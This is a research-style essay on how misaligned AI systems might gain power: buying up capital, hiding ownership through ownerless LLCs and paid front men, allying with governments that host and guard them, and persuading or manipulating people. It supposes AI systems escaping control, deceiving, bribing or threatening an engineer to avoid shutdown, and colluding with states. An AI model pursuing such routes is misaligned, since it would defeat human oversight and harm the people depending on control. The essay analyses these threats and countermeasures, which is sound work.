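Suppose AI systems already own 0.1% of the world's capital. Their capital grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 5%. The ratio of AI capital to other capital starts at 1 to 999 and increases each year by a factor of 1.3/1.05, or about 1.24. AI systems own half when the ratio reaches 1, so the number of years *t* satisfies

(1.3/1.05)ᵗ = 999

which gives *t* = ln 999 / ln 1.238, or about 32 years. If AI capital doubles every year instead, it takes about 11.

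This assumes that the AI systems reinvest everything they earn, pay no tax and never have anything seized. It also assumes that they keep finding investments as good as their first ones. Here is what happens to the 32 years when each assumption changes:

| Change | Years until AI systems own half |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| They spend half their returns | 76 |
| A 40% tax on their returns only | 59 |
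| A 40% tax on everyone's returns | 51 |
| One early seizure of half their capital | 36 |
| Growth drops to 10% once they own 1% | 110 |

A single seizure hardly matters, because capital growing this fast soon makes up the loss, but a permanent tax matters much more. An 83% tax on AI systems' returns would cut their capital's growth to 5% a year and keep their share constant. If their capital doubled every year, the tax would have to be 95%. Repeated seizures would also be effective. If there were a 5% chance each year that governments took everything, the AI systems would have a 57% chance of avoiding this for 11 years, but only a 19% chance of avoiding it for 32.

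The last row may be the most realistic. Someone with $1 million can double it by finding a few bargains, but an owner of half the world has already bought them and can grow only as fast as somebody can build factories, mines and power stations. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, averaged gains of about 20% a year over six decades, but its growth slowed as it got bigger. It is worth about $1 trillion, roughly 0.2% of the world's wealth. Unlike Buffett, AI systems that automated construction and research could raise the limit on growth for the whole economy.

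The starting share is also large. The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so 0.1% of it is $500 billion. A business that started with $1,000 and doubled every year would take 29 years to get there. AI systems own nothing today, and all 15 of the businesses with $1,000 shrank.

In 2026, four AI companies may together spend more than the 0.1% in the calculation. In October, Fortune reported 2026 investment plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion, much of it for data centres. People own those companies, directly or through pension funds. But an AI system that ended up making the decisions at one of them, as the adviser did at the insurance firm in Rotterdam, would control its spending without first saving for several decades or owning any shares.

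### Who would own it on paper

Companies are legal persons, which is why a bakery can own its ovens and sue a supplier. AI systems have no legal personhood, so any money an agent makes belongs to whoever runs it or to the company it works for.

Software can control cryptocurrency without legally owning it, because it can store a wallet's secret key, and anyone with the key can spend what is in the wallet. In 2024 fans sent cryptocurrency to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, and its holdings were at one point worth millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. A system with sole control of the key could pay for some servers, but it would still need somebody to sign for a house or a power station.

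Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested in 2014 that American company law might already let a program control property without being a legal person itself. A limited liability company, or LLC, belongs to its "members" and needs no board of directors. Bayern imagined a person who sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. The program would then run a company that no human owns. Because the company is a legal person, it could hold land, hire people and sue.

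The model law that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern thought the founding agreement could override that rule. Another possible way around it is to make two companies each other's only member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts wouldn't interpret the statutes to allow ownerless companies, and he may well be right about a judge who understood the arrangement. But judges never examine most companies, and one like this could trade for years before a dispute drew attention to its ownership.

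Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned against the idea in the 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*. A company under a program's control would be well suited to crime, since nobody can jail it and it can copy itself to evade the police. LoPucki doubted that any single state could prevent this. States earn fees from registering companies, and a company that registers where the rules are loosest can usually do business elsewhere.

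A human front man is simpler and needs no new legal theory, but he would legally own the property. Suppose an AI system pays somebody $200,000 a year to hold $10 million for it. That person could keep the money, which equals 50 years' pay, and the AI system could not sue. If it instead pays 100 people $20,000 a year each to hold $100,000 each, anyone who keeps the money gains only five years' pay, and most of them may prefer the steady income. But the system would then spend $2 million a year on front men, a fifth of the $10 million, and any of them could go to the police. It could pay less by threatening them or by finding people who believe in its cause.

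Governments don't look very hard for hidden owners. A 2021 US law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Companies also fill in such forms with the names of people, so one whose sole human owner follows an AI system's instructions could answer every question truthfully without revealing the AI's role.

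Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws make it harder for an AI system to claim property in its own name, but do little to stop people from holding property on its behalf or company directors from signing whatever their software recommends. An Ohio bill from 2025 would also stop AI systems from serving as company directors or officers, but it would not cover an AI system that advises a company without holding a title. The bans can also make an AI system's property harder to seize, because if it legally belongs to a person, that person's constitutional rights protect it and a government must normally pay compensation to take it.

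Others would give AI systems a few of a person's rights and duties. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that personhood is a set of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. For example, a country could let an agent make contracts and hold money that people it harmed could claim, without letting it vote. The form of company proposed in *How to Count AIs* is another such compromise. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised AI personhood in a 2025 discussion paper without recommending it.

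Assadi proposes a broader version in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He says AI systems should be able to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. He would give these rights only to systems whose desires stay much the same from one situation to the next, which he thought ruled out the models of early 2026. People could own anything except the AI systems.

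Whether such rights would make people safer depends on the arguments about trade and war. They would make this route to control easier in one way, because AI systems would no longer need front men who might betray them and could defend their property in court. But their wealth would also appear in public registers, where governments could measure it, tax it and notice if it was growing by 30% a year.

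### Why a landowner is not a government

At the 2025 average price of American farmland, about $4,350 an acre, $740 billion would buy 170 million acres, roughly the area of Texas, though sellers would raise their prices long before the purchase was complete. The new owner would still pay property tax and would need permission to build a chip factory, which the county could refuse. The sheriff could enter with a warrant, and the state could force a sale at a fair price to build a road.

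Governments also restrict who can buy land. In 2025 Texas barred companies and many citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying most land in the state. Lawmakers could similarly ban buyers that take orders from AI systems, but officials would first have to identify those buyers.

When governments feel threatened, they can take property without paying for it. The United States seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer during the First World War and auctioned it off in 1918. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had nuclear weapons and a clear legal title to the money but did not get it back. The shares and bank deposits of an AI system with no state behind it would be easier to freeze.

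A government can freeze a bank account by changing an entry in a computer, but to shut down a data centre it has to send people or cut off the power. Officials may hesitate to do that if local hospitals, banks and water companies use the same data centre. This is why Karnofsky's AI headquarters would need buildings and machines as well as savings, and why its owners would want customers that the public depends on.

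### How owners get their way

AI systems could control half of the world's capital while owning much less than half. Suppose they own 51% of company A, which puts all its money into 51% of company B, which does the same with company C. Other investors hold the rest at each level. The AI systems can outvote everyone at C, though only about 13% of the money in C is theirs. If they could arrange all the world's capital like this, they would need to own only about 6.6% of it to control half, and they would control half in 20 years instead of 32. Regulators have broken up such pyramids before, and investors might refuse to buy shares that gave them no say.

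Owners can also get governments to give way without holding public office, if officials believe the owners might invest elsewhere. In May 2018 Seattle's council voted to tax large employers $275 per worker to pay for housing. Amazon had already stopped planning a new office tower because of the proposal, and the council repealed the tax within a month of the vote.

Some landowners have gained their own local governments. In 1967 Florida let Disney set up a special district around its new theme park, where landowners had one vote per acre. The district was allowed to write its own building rules and even build a nuclear power station. Disney later criticised a state law about schools, and in 2023 Florida gave the governor the right to appoint the district's board. In May 2025 the people living around SpaceX's launch site in Texas voted 212 to 6 to turn it into a city called Starbase. Most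 of the voters worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did. Like SpaceX, an AI system can't vote in a city election, but it could house and employ people who can.

The Florida case suggests that running a local government gives a landowner little protection once the state withdraws its support. Landowners have done better when a stronger state backed them. In the early 1950s Guatemala took unused land from the United Fruit Company, its largest landowner, and offered about $3 an acre, the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded about $75 an acre. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup, and the new government gave the land back. Historians still argue about how much the company's lobbying mattered compared with the US government's fear of communism. Either way, the company got its land back because the United States was willing to overthrow a government,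 not because the company owned so much of the country.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how companies might gain this kind of backing at home. He imagines that governments desperate for growth, and afraid of falling behind rivals, give AI companies a separate set of rules. The companies use this advantage to buy other industries, such as energy and logistics, until much of the world economy belongs to what he calls a "parallel economy", mainly in the United States and China. Security agencies then become the companies' partners. The companies could punish a country by cutting off the AI services it runs on, which would have an effect like that of a national strike.

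Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on rivals struggling to catch up with the leading companies. In his scenario a human elite holds the power, and he thinks people worry too much about machines escaping control and too little about who controls them. But if AI systems came to make such a company's decisions, they would control its mines, power stations and government contracts without buying them.

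### What this route would take

By the estimate based on Karnofsky's figures, a million copies of an AI system would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $1.75 billion a year. The $698 Fable received from its customers, before costs, would rent one chip for about two weeks.

To buy land and capital on a large scale, AI systems would first have to run businesses profitably in many industries at once, after paying for their own chips. They would also have to handle tax, lawsuits and hostile customers without human help. A system with secret aims would need to manage the people acting as its fronts and hide the links between its companies. Today's agents have made money from office vending machines, with help, and have lost money on nearly everything else. But they have improved quickly. In 2025 an agent was giving away tungsten cubes it was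 meant to sell, and by late 2026 another could set up a business, advertise it and sell to strangers within three days.

Many people would have to miss what was happening or decide not to act. Banks would have to open accounts without finding out who gave the orders, and company registries would have to continue not asking who did. Tax authorities would have to tax AI profits lightly or not at all for decades. Competition authorities would have to allow the takeovers. Some of this neglect is normal already, but it is hard to imagine all of it lasting 32 years while the buyers' share of the world's capital grew from 0.1% to half. It would be much easier for the buyers to avoid being stopped for 11 years. And if AI systems were running companies that already own a great deal, there might be no purchases for anyone to block.

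In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its shop and café, which gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so that they can run a business for whoever signs up. According to technews, the company admits that large numbers of neglected businesses would cause more accidents, and says that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. AI systems will have completed the first step if one of these businesses pays its own chip bills for a year without anyone having to approve its purchases.

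## Alliances between AI systems and governments

A government can freeze an AI system's money and cut power to its servers only if both are within its reach. United Fruit got its land in Guatemala back because a stronger state took its side, and a misaligned AI system might also look for a state to back it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Patel about several kinds of AI takeover, Shulman described how this could happen.

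### What each side could offer

The AI systems in Shulman's account have already gained control of the computers that were supposed to monitor them. If a system had to act before people built it more chips and robots, it would have a lot of knowledge but hardly any machines. It could trade with governments, which have land, power stations, workers and armies.

The AI systems might contact countries "on the outs with the world system", such as North Korea, or approach China or Russia if the United States was ahead in AI. They would ask for workers and infrastructure to build robots and server farms that the AI systems would control. In return, they would give the country technology to catch up with its rivals. Shulman thought the knowledge inside the most advanced AI might be worth as much as the planet, so the AI systems could offer generous terms.

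AI systems could offer a government military help in exchange for its cooperation. Shulman recalled that when American and Iraqi forces met in the Iraq wars, Iraqi losses were something like 100 times as high, largely because American weapons hit their targets. Better software could make an ally's existing missiles and drones more accurate before any new factories were built. It might also help the ally find its rivals' hidden submarines and mobile nuclear missiles. A strong enough country could then protect the AI servers on its territory from anyone who wanted to shut them down.

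Many rulers worry more about a coup than about an invasion. Shulman expected AI systems to be able to watch everybody through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. He was explaining why a guerrilla war against AI rulers would fail, but a dictator who fears a coup might value this surveillance more than economic growth.

Patel hoped that no government, not even China's or Russia's, would be stupid enough to help AI systems build robot armies. Shulman replied that a government might agree to help for fear that another would. The AI systems could also argue that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to live under human rule, and that treating their allies well would take little of what they had. They could threaten leaders who still refused. Patel suggested that an AI system might pose as a criminal gang that needed a server farm, so the host wouldn't know that it was hosting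 an AI.

Shulman's argument depends on the AI systems offering something the host can't get more safely elsewhere. Any government can already download capable AI models for free and run them on its own computers, without giving an escaped system a server farm. An escaped system would therefore need to be far ahead of the free models. A government with good hackers could also steal a leading model instead of bargaining with it, but this is only a partial obstacle for the AI, because a stolen copy of a misaligned model has the same goals as the original. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take it for this reason.

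Each side would also have to trust the other. Shulman suggested that the AI systems could start with gifts whose value the host could check immediately. The host could cheat too, by collecting the designs and then sending soldiers to switch off the servers. The AI systems could guard against this by delivering their technology in instalments and keeping copies of themselves in other countries. The host could still switch off the servers until robots ran the power station and guarded the building.

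In 2023, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. His estimate covers every route he could think of, including those in which no government takes part.

### The host's choice

Suppose a successful deal would double a country's income. If other states find out and punish it, the country loses 60% of its income and gets none of the benefits. With *q* as the probability of punishment, the deal pays on average when

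(1 − *q*) × 100 > *q* × 60

which is true while *q* is below 100/160, or 62.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a country could risk and still come out ahead. Here is how the limit moves when one thing changes at a time:

| Situation | The deal pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 62.5% |
| Punishment costs 20% of income | 83% |
| Punishment costs all of it | 50% |
| If the country refuses, a rival accepts and the country loses 30% | 81% |
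| 80% chance that the AI keeps its word; betrayal costs all income | 50% |
| 60% chance that the AI keeps its word; betrayal costs all income | 25% |
| 50% chance that the AI keeps its word; betrayal costs all income | Never |

Doubts about the AI's promises discourage the host more than threats from outside do. A government that thinks the AI is as likely to betray it as to keep its word should refuse even if nobody would ever punish it. If betrayal only meant that the technology never arrived, a government that gave the AI the same odds would still accept at any *q* below 45%. The host's decision therefore depends heavily on whether it sees the AI as a possible conqueror or just as an unreliable supplier.

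States can make punishment more likely by threatening it jointly. If each of five states has a 20% chance of punishing the host, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which is just enough to deter the host. In practice, each state might wait for another to take the risk, or quietly ask the host for a share of the technology. Agreeing in advance to act together would help with both problems.

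Joint action can also make the punishment more severe, but sanctions alone rarely cost a country 60% of its income. After the UN Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea in 2017, the country's exports fell by more than 80% in a year, but South Korea's central bank estimated that its economy shrank by about 4%. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. If the punishment costs only 4% of income, a deal that doubles income is worth taking at any *q* up to 96%.

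Some governments would accept much worse odds. Suppose a country is about to lose a war that will cost it 80% of its income. The AI's help would prevent the defeat, even if other states then punished the country by cutting its income by 60%. The country does better to accept the help even if punishment is certain. Rulers also don't always care about national income. One who expects to die in prison if he loses power may risk the country's income to stay in office.

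Punishment by other states would probably become less likely as the AI system armed its host, so those states would have to act early, when they had the least evidence.

### Cortés, Pizarro, Afonso and the East India Company

Shulman compared AI systems looking for allies to the conquistadors. Kokotajlo had explored the comparison in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer places far bigger than itself, even if its technology and diplomacy are only somewhat better than its enemies'.

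Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When the Spaniards had to fight their way out of the Aztec capital in 1520, their allies in the city of Tlaxcala, who resented the Aztecs, took in the survivors. For the final assault on the capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Spain later broke its treaties with its local allies and ruled them too, though Tlaxcala kept some privileges.

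Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor and gave orders through him, then killed him and allied with some of his generals. The Spaniards also ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. He later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Pizarro's allies gave him an existing government that its subjects were used to obeying.

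Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with around a thousand soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Like Cortés and Pizarro, he relied on quarrels among local rulers, and all three men were also fighting or disobeying other Europeans at the time. Kokotajlo concluded that AI systems might not need to be united, or have miraculous weapons, to take over. He imagined a war between people and "humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advised side wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

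The British East India Company is a closer precedent in some ways, because it came to India to trade. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, its commander Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the enemy's generals, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside during the battle. Mir Jafar became ruler and paid the company a fortune, but it deposed him three years later. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the revenue paid for more Indian soldiers. Like Shulman's AI systems, the company used local rulers' money and men to become stronger than any of those rulers.

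Kokotajlo overlooked some of the conquistadors' failures when he wrote that they didn't have many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and couldn't take it, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals. Readers also objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, that it killed his allies as well, and that plague didn't help Afonso. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read history books on the conquests and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

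A more important flaw in the comparison is that AI systems depend more on outside supplies. A Spanish soldier could eat local maize and fight for years with the sword he brought. An AI system needs chips that only a few factories can make, and very few potential hosts have such a factory. If the chip-making countries refuse to sell, the host can't make the chips itself, however many workers it has.

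The Aztecs had never heard of Spain when Cortés arrived, but a president who gets an offer from an AI system can read about Cortés and contact the American or Chinese government. Some governments have taken a stronger power's technology without losing their independence. After 1868, Japan hired thousands of foreign experts, learned what it needed and sent most of them home. A government that hosts AI systems would hope to repeat this, but those systems might be able to copy themselves and run the country's factories alone, which Japan's foreign experts couldn't do.

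One reader of Kokotajlo's essay wondered why small groups don't take over countries like this today. The reader's first explanation was that international law or a leading power might punish them.

### Deterring a host

The best-known proposal for punishing dangerous AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to dominate them or to escape control, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think this threat of sabotage already exists, and that states should make it clearer so that nobody misreads an attack.

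The sabotage would start with spying and go on to secret tampering, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, a state could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Burying the data centre wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. Most countries that might host an AI system couldn't afford to build one underground.

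The proposal fits a host state well in one respect. Great powers often protect their client states from each other, but an AI system that nobody controls threatens every great power, so the United States and China would both have reason to want the server farm gone.

The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose fits less well in other ways, because it is mainly meant for superpowers racing to build AI. Sabotage at one site wouldn't remove an AI system that had copies elsewhere. Hacking, the cheapest option, would work worst against an AI system that was better at it than the attackers. That leaves bombing, which states have used against weak countries but avoided against well-armed ones. Israel destroyed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but nobody has bombed North Korea's. Threatening the AI systems directly may not work at all. Shulman thinks they might not mind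 losing many copies as long as a few survived to rebuild.

Controlling chips may therefore do more to prevent an alliance than threatening to bomb the host. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to record where advanced chips are and stop smugglers from supplying "rogue actors", which include small pariah states. By the earlier estimate, a million copies of an AI system would need about 100,000 H100 chips and 110 megawatts, or about 4% of the electricity North Korea generates. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $2.5 billion, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has already stolen billions through hacking. Buying that many chips unnoticed would be much harder than finding the power or the money. But these controls would do little to stop China, which makes its own AI chips, or a friendly country that had bought its chips legally before it allied with an AI system.

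### Not knowing who attacked

Other states can punish a host only if they notice what it is doing, correctly identify who is responsible and are willing to act. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%. That is below 62.5%, so the deal in the first example would still be worthwhile.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might handle the problem of identification. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it until a week later, when the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the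 world's computers and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The participants wanted different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while seeking its help. Some measures made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and having a plan to disable dangerous robots. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so far.

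RAND wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show how likely it is. Also, about two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, not current or former officials. But the same dilemma came up in all four groups, including one made up entirely of people from government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, built a crisis scenario around similar doubts in *Responding to the Unknown*. In that scenario, there were signs of both a loss of control at an AI company and foreign interference.

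An alliance between an AI system and a government would make it harder to identify who was behind an attack, because the two could carry it out together. The AI system could also attack on its own from the host government's networks, or imitate Chinese hackers so that the two countries best able to stop it prepared to fight each other. A government could order an attack and blame it on a rogue AI. RAND's participants wanted a much better ability to trace AI attacks quickly, and noted that most people with the skills to do this work at private companies.

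### AI in government posts

Governments have started giving AI systems official titles. Romania's prime minister introduced an AI "honorary adviser" in 2023 to summarise what citizens were saying online. On 11 September 2025, Albania became the first country to appoint an AI system as a cabinet minister, according to the EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025). The minister, called Diella, is supposed to oversee public procurement. Its speech to parliament a week later included the statement that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

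Diella, Albania's AI minister, has much less power than its title suggests. It began as a chatbot in January 2025, and by August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of Diella making decisions autonomously. The state agency that developed Diella is under investigation, and prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group, though those tenders did not include Diella's development.

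Opposition members of parliament challenged the appointment of Diella, the AI minister, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. This leaves little room for an AI minister with powers of its own. The court also found that the appointment had not created a new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). People are still legally responsible for whatever Diella does.

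Albania plans to delegate more work to AI. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes 83 AI assistants, due by the end of 2026, that would each serve one member of parliament by recording sessions, briefing the member on what they missed and suggesting how to respond in debates. In November, Prime Minister Edi Rama said in Paris that the country was aiming to carry out public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

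None of this is an alliance, because in an alliance each side can withhold something the other wants. Diella has no servers of its own and works without conditions, and the government can switch it off or replace it with another model. If ministers came to sign whatever it recommended, they would lose control as the Rotterdam sisters did, without anyone having made a bargain.

Delegation could still make a government reluctant to act against an AI system. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting the government's mistake. A misaligned system from a state-backed developer would get some of the protection that Shulman's AI systems have to bargain for.

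### What an alliance would take

To make the kind of deal Shulman described, an AI system would first have to copy itself out of its developer's control or get someone to steal a working copy. It would then have to reach people with real authority and convince them that it was neither a hoax nor a foreign intelligence operation. After that, it would have to maintain a secret relationship for months with officials who might arrest each other or sell the story. It would also need to know enough about weapons or industry to keep the host interested, and it would have to stay well ahead of obedient models the host could use instead.

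The main advantage of an alliance over buying property is that the AI system would need little money of its own, because the host government would supply the buildings, electricity and guards. If one government agreed, an AI system with no savings could get a protected site in a year or two, whereas the systems in the earlier calculation needed decades to buy half the world's capital. The AI system would still need a source of chips.

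An alliance between an AI system and a government could succeed only if several groups of people failed to stop it. The developer would have to lose control of a model and either not notice or not tell anyone. Sellers and customs officers would have to let a large order of chips through. Intelligence agencies would have to miss the new data centre or misread its purpose, or their governments would have to choose to share the technology rather than destroy it. Inside the host country, the generals and engineers who understood the deal would have to go along with it. One desperate ruler could be enough to start such an alliance, and it would require fewer people to be careless or greedy than a slow purchase of the world's capital by AI systems would.

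The AI systems of 2026 are a long way from forming such alliances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test and had no plan to run anywhere else. Models that struggle to get past a bank's identity checks would also struggle to win the trust of a suspicious security service. They also have little to offer a government that can rent the same model from its developer for a few dollars an hour.

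A government might start to protect an AI system long before the two could negotiate a treaty. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because its users complained. A defence ministry that had built its air defences around a model could go further and order the developer to keep it running, even if the developer wanted to withdraw the model because it had misbehaved.

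## Persuasion and manipulation

Users got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which the model couldn't have done itself. A misaligned system might try to win that kind of help, from one engineer or from millions of voters. If it succeeded, it would need few weapons and little money, because people would hand over what it was seeking.

### Four ways to get someone's help

Suppose an engineer at a data centre has orders to switch off a misaligned AI system. The system could truthfully point out that a hospital's booking software runs on the same servers. It could deceive him with a forged message from his manager cancelling the order. If he has talked to it every evening since his divorce, it could exploit his attachment by telling him how much it will miss him. It could also offer him $50,000 or threaten to reveal something he told it in confidence.

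*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) separates rational persuasion from manipulation by whether the person can still think the decision through. The engineer can weigh good reasons, but lies and appeals that play on his fear or guilt bypass his judgement, and coercion takes away his options. The defences also differ, since a phone call to the manager would expose the forged message but wouldn't stop the engineer from taking a bribe he wanted.

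An AI system that needed help from a few officials could study each of them and combine all these methods. Succeeding with one official might be enough. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. But an official who reported a bribe or a forgery could expose the whole scheme.

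Workers are easier to win over, mainly because they are paid. The technicians with earpieces would need no convincing as long as they believed they had an ordinary employer. But nobody can secretly bribe or threaten millions of voters, so an AI system that wanted them to support legal personhood for AI would have to rely on arguments, lies and emotional attachment.

### How far a conversation moves people

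Most of the evidence concerns political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, which tested 19 AI models on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the AI models moved opinion by about 9 points. A month later, the researchers contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

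Voters' views of candidates are harder to move, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Similar chats moved voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. Roughly a third of the American effect lasted a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

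Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). For text chats with strangers, research on newer models has largely settled the question in AI's favour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people in almost 19,000 conversations. One group was made up of debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

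| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them. Five to ten months later, however, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

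AI can also get people to act. In the same project, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, and people who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found, in separate experiments with 14,779 people, that chatting with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in another. The AI models and prompts that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

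Given that last result, an AI system that wanted a campaign for AI rights to help it take control might do better to mobilise existing sympathisers than to convert opponents.

### Why it works, and what happens to the truth

AI persuades mainly by producing a lot of information quickly. In the contest with debaters, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

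The 2025 experiments support this. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Training also helped. An update to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. They also raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. A leading developer's safeguards therefore wouldn't stop other people from getting persuasive AI.

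Personal details helped little, adding less than half a point. Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly better than a generic one.

The fact-checking system rated 81% of all the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but for the updated GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by an estimated 16 points, and about 30% of its claims would be wrong. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, who worked on both the Science and the Nature papers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods,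 can sway voters*.

This is only mildly comforting, because people hardly noticed the false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. A system with a secret aim could hide a few important lies among dozens of true statements.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them. People working alone got 70% right, compared with 62% when a human persuader with a cash incentive argued for wrong answers and 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. People who had apparently seen through one of Claude's false arguments followed its later advice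 much less often, while those who had apparently seen through a human's kept following that person's advice as often as before.

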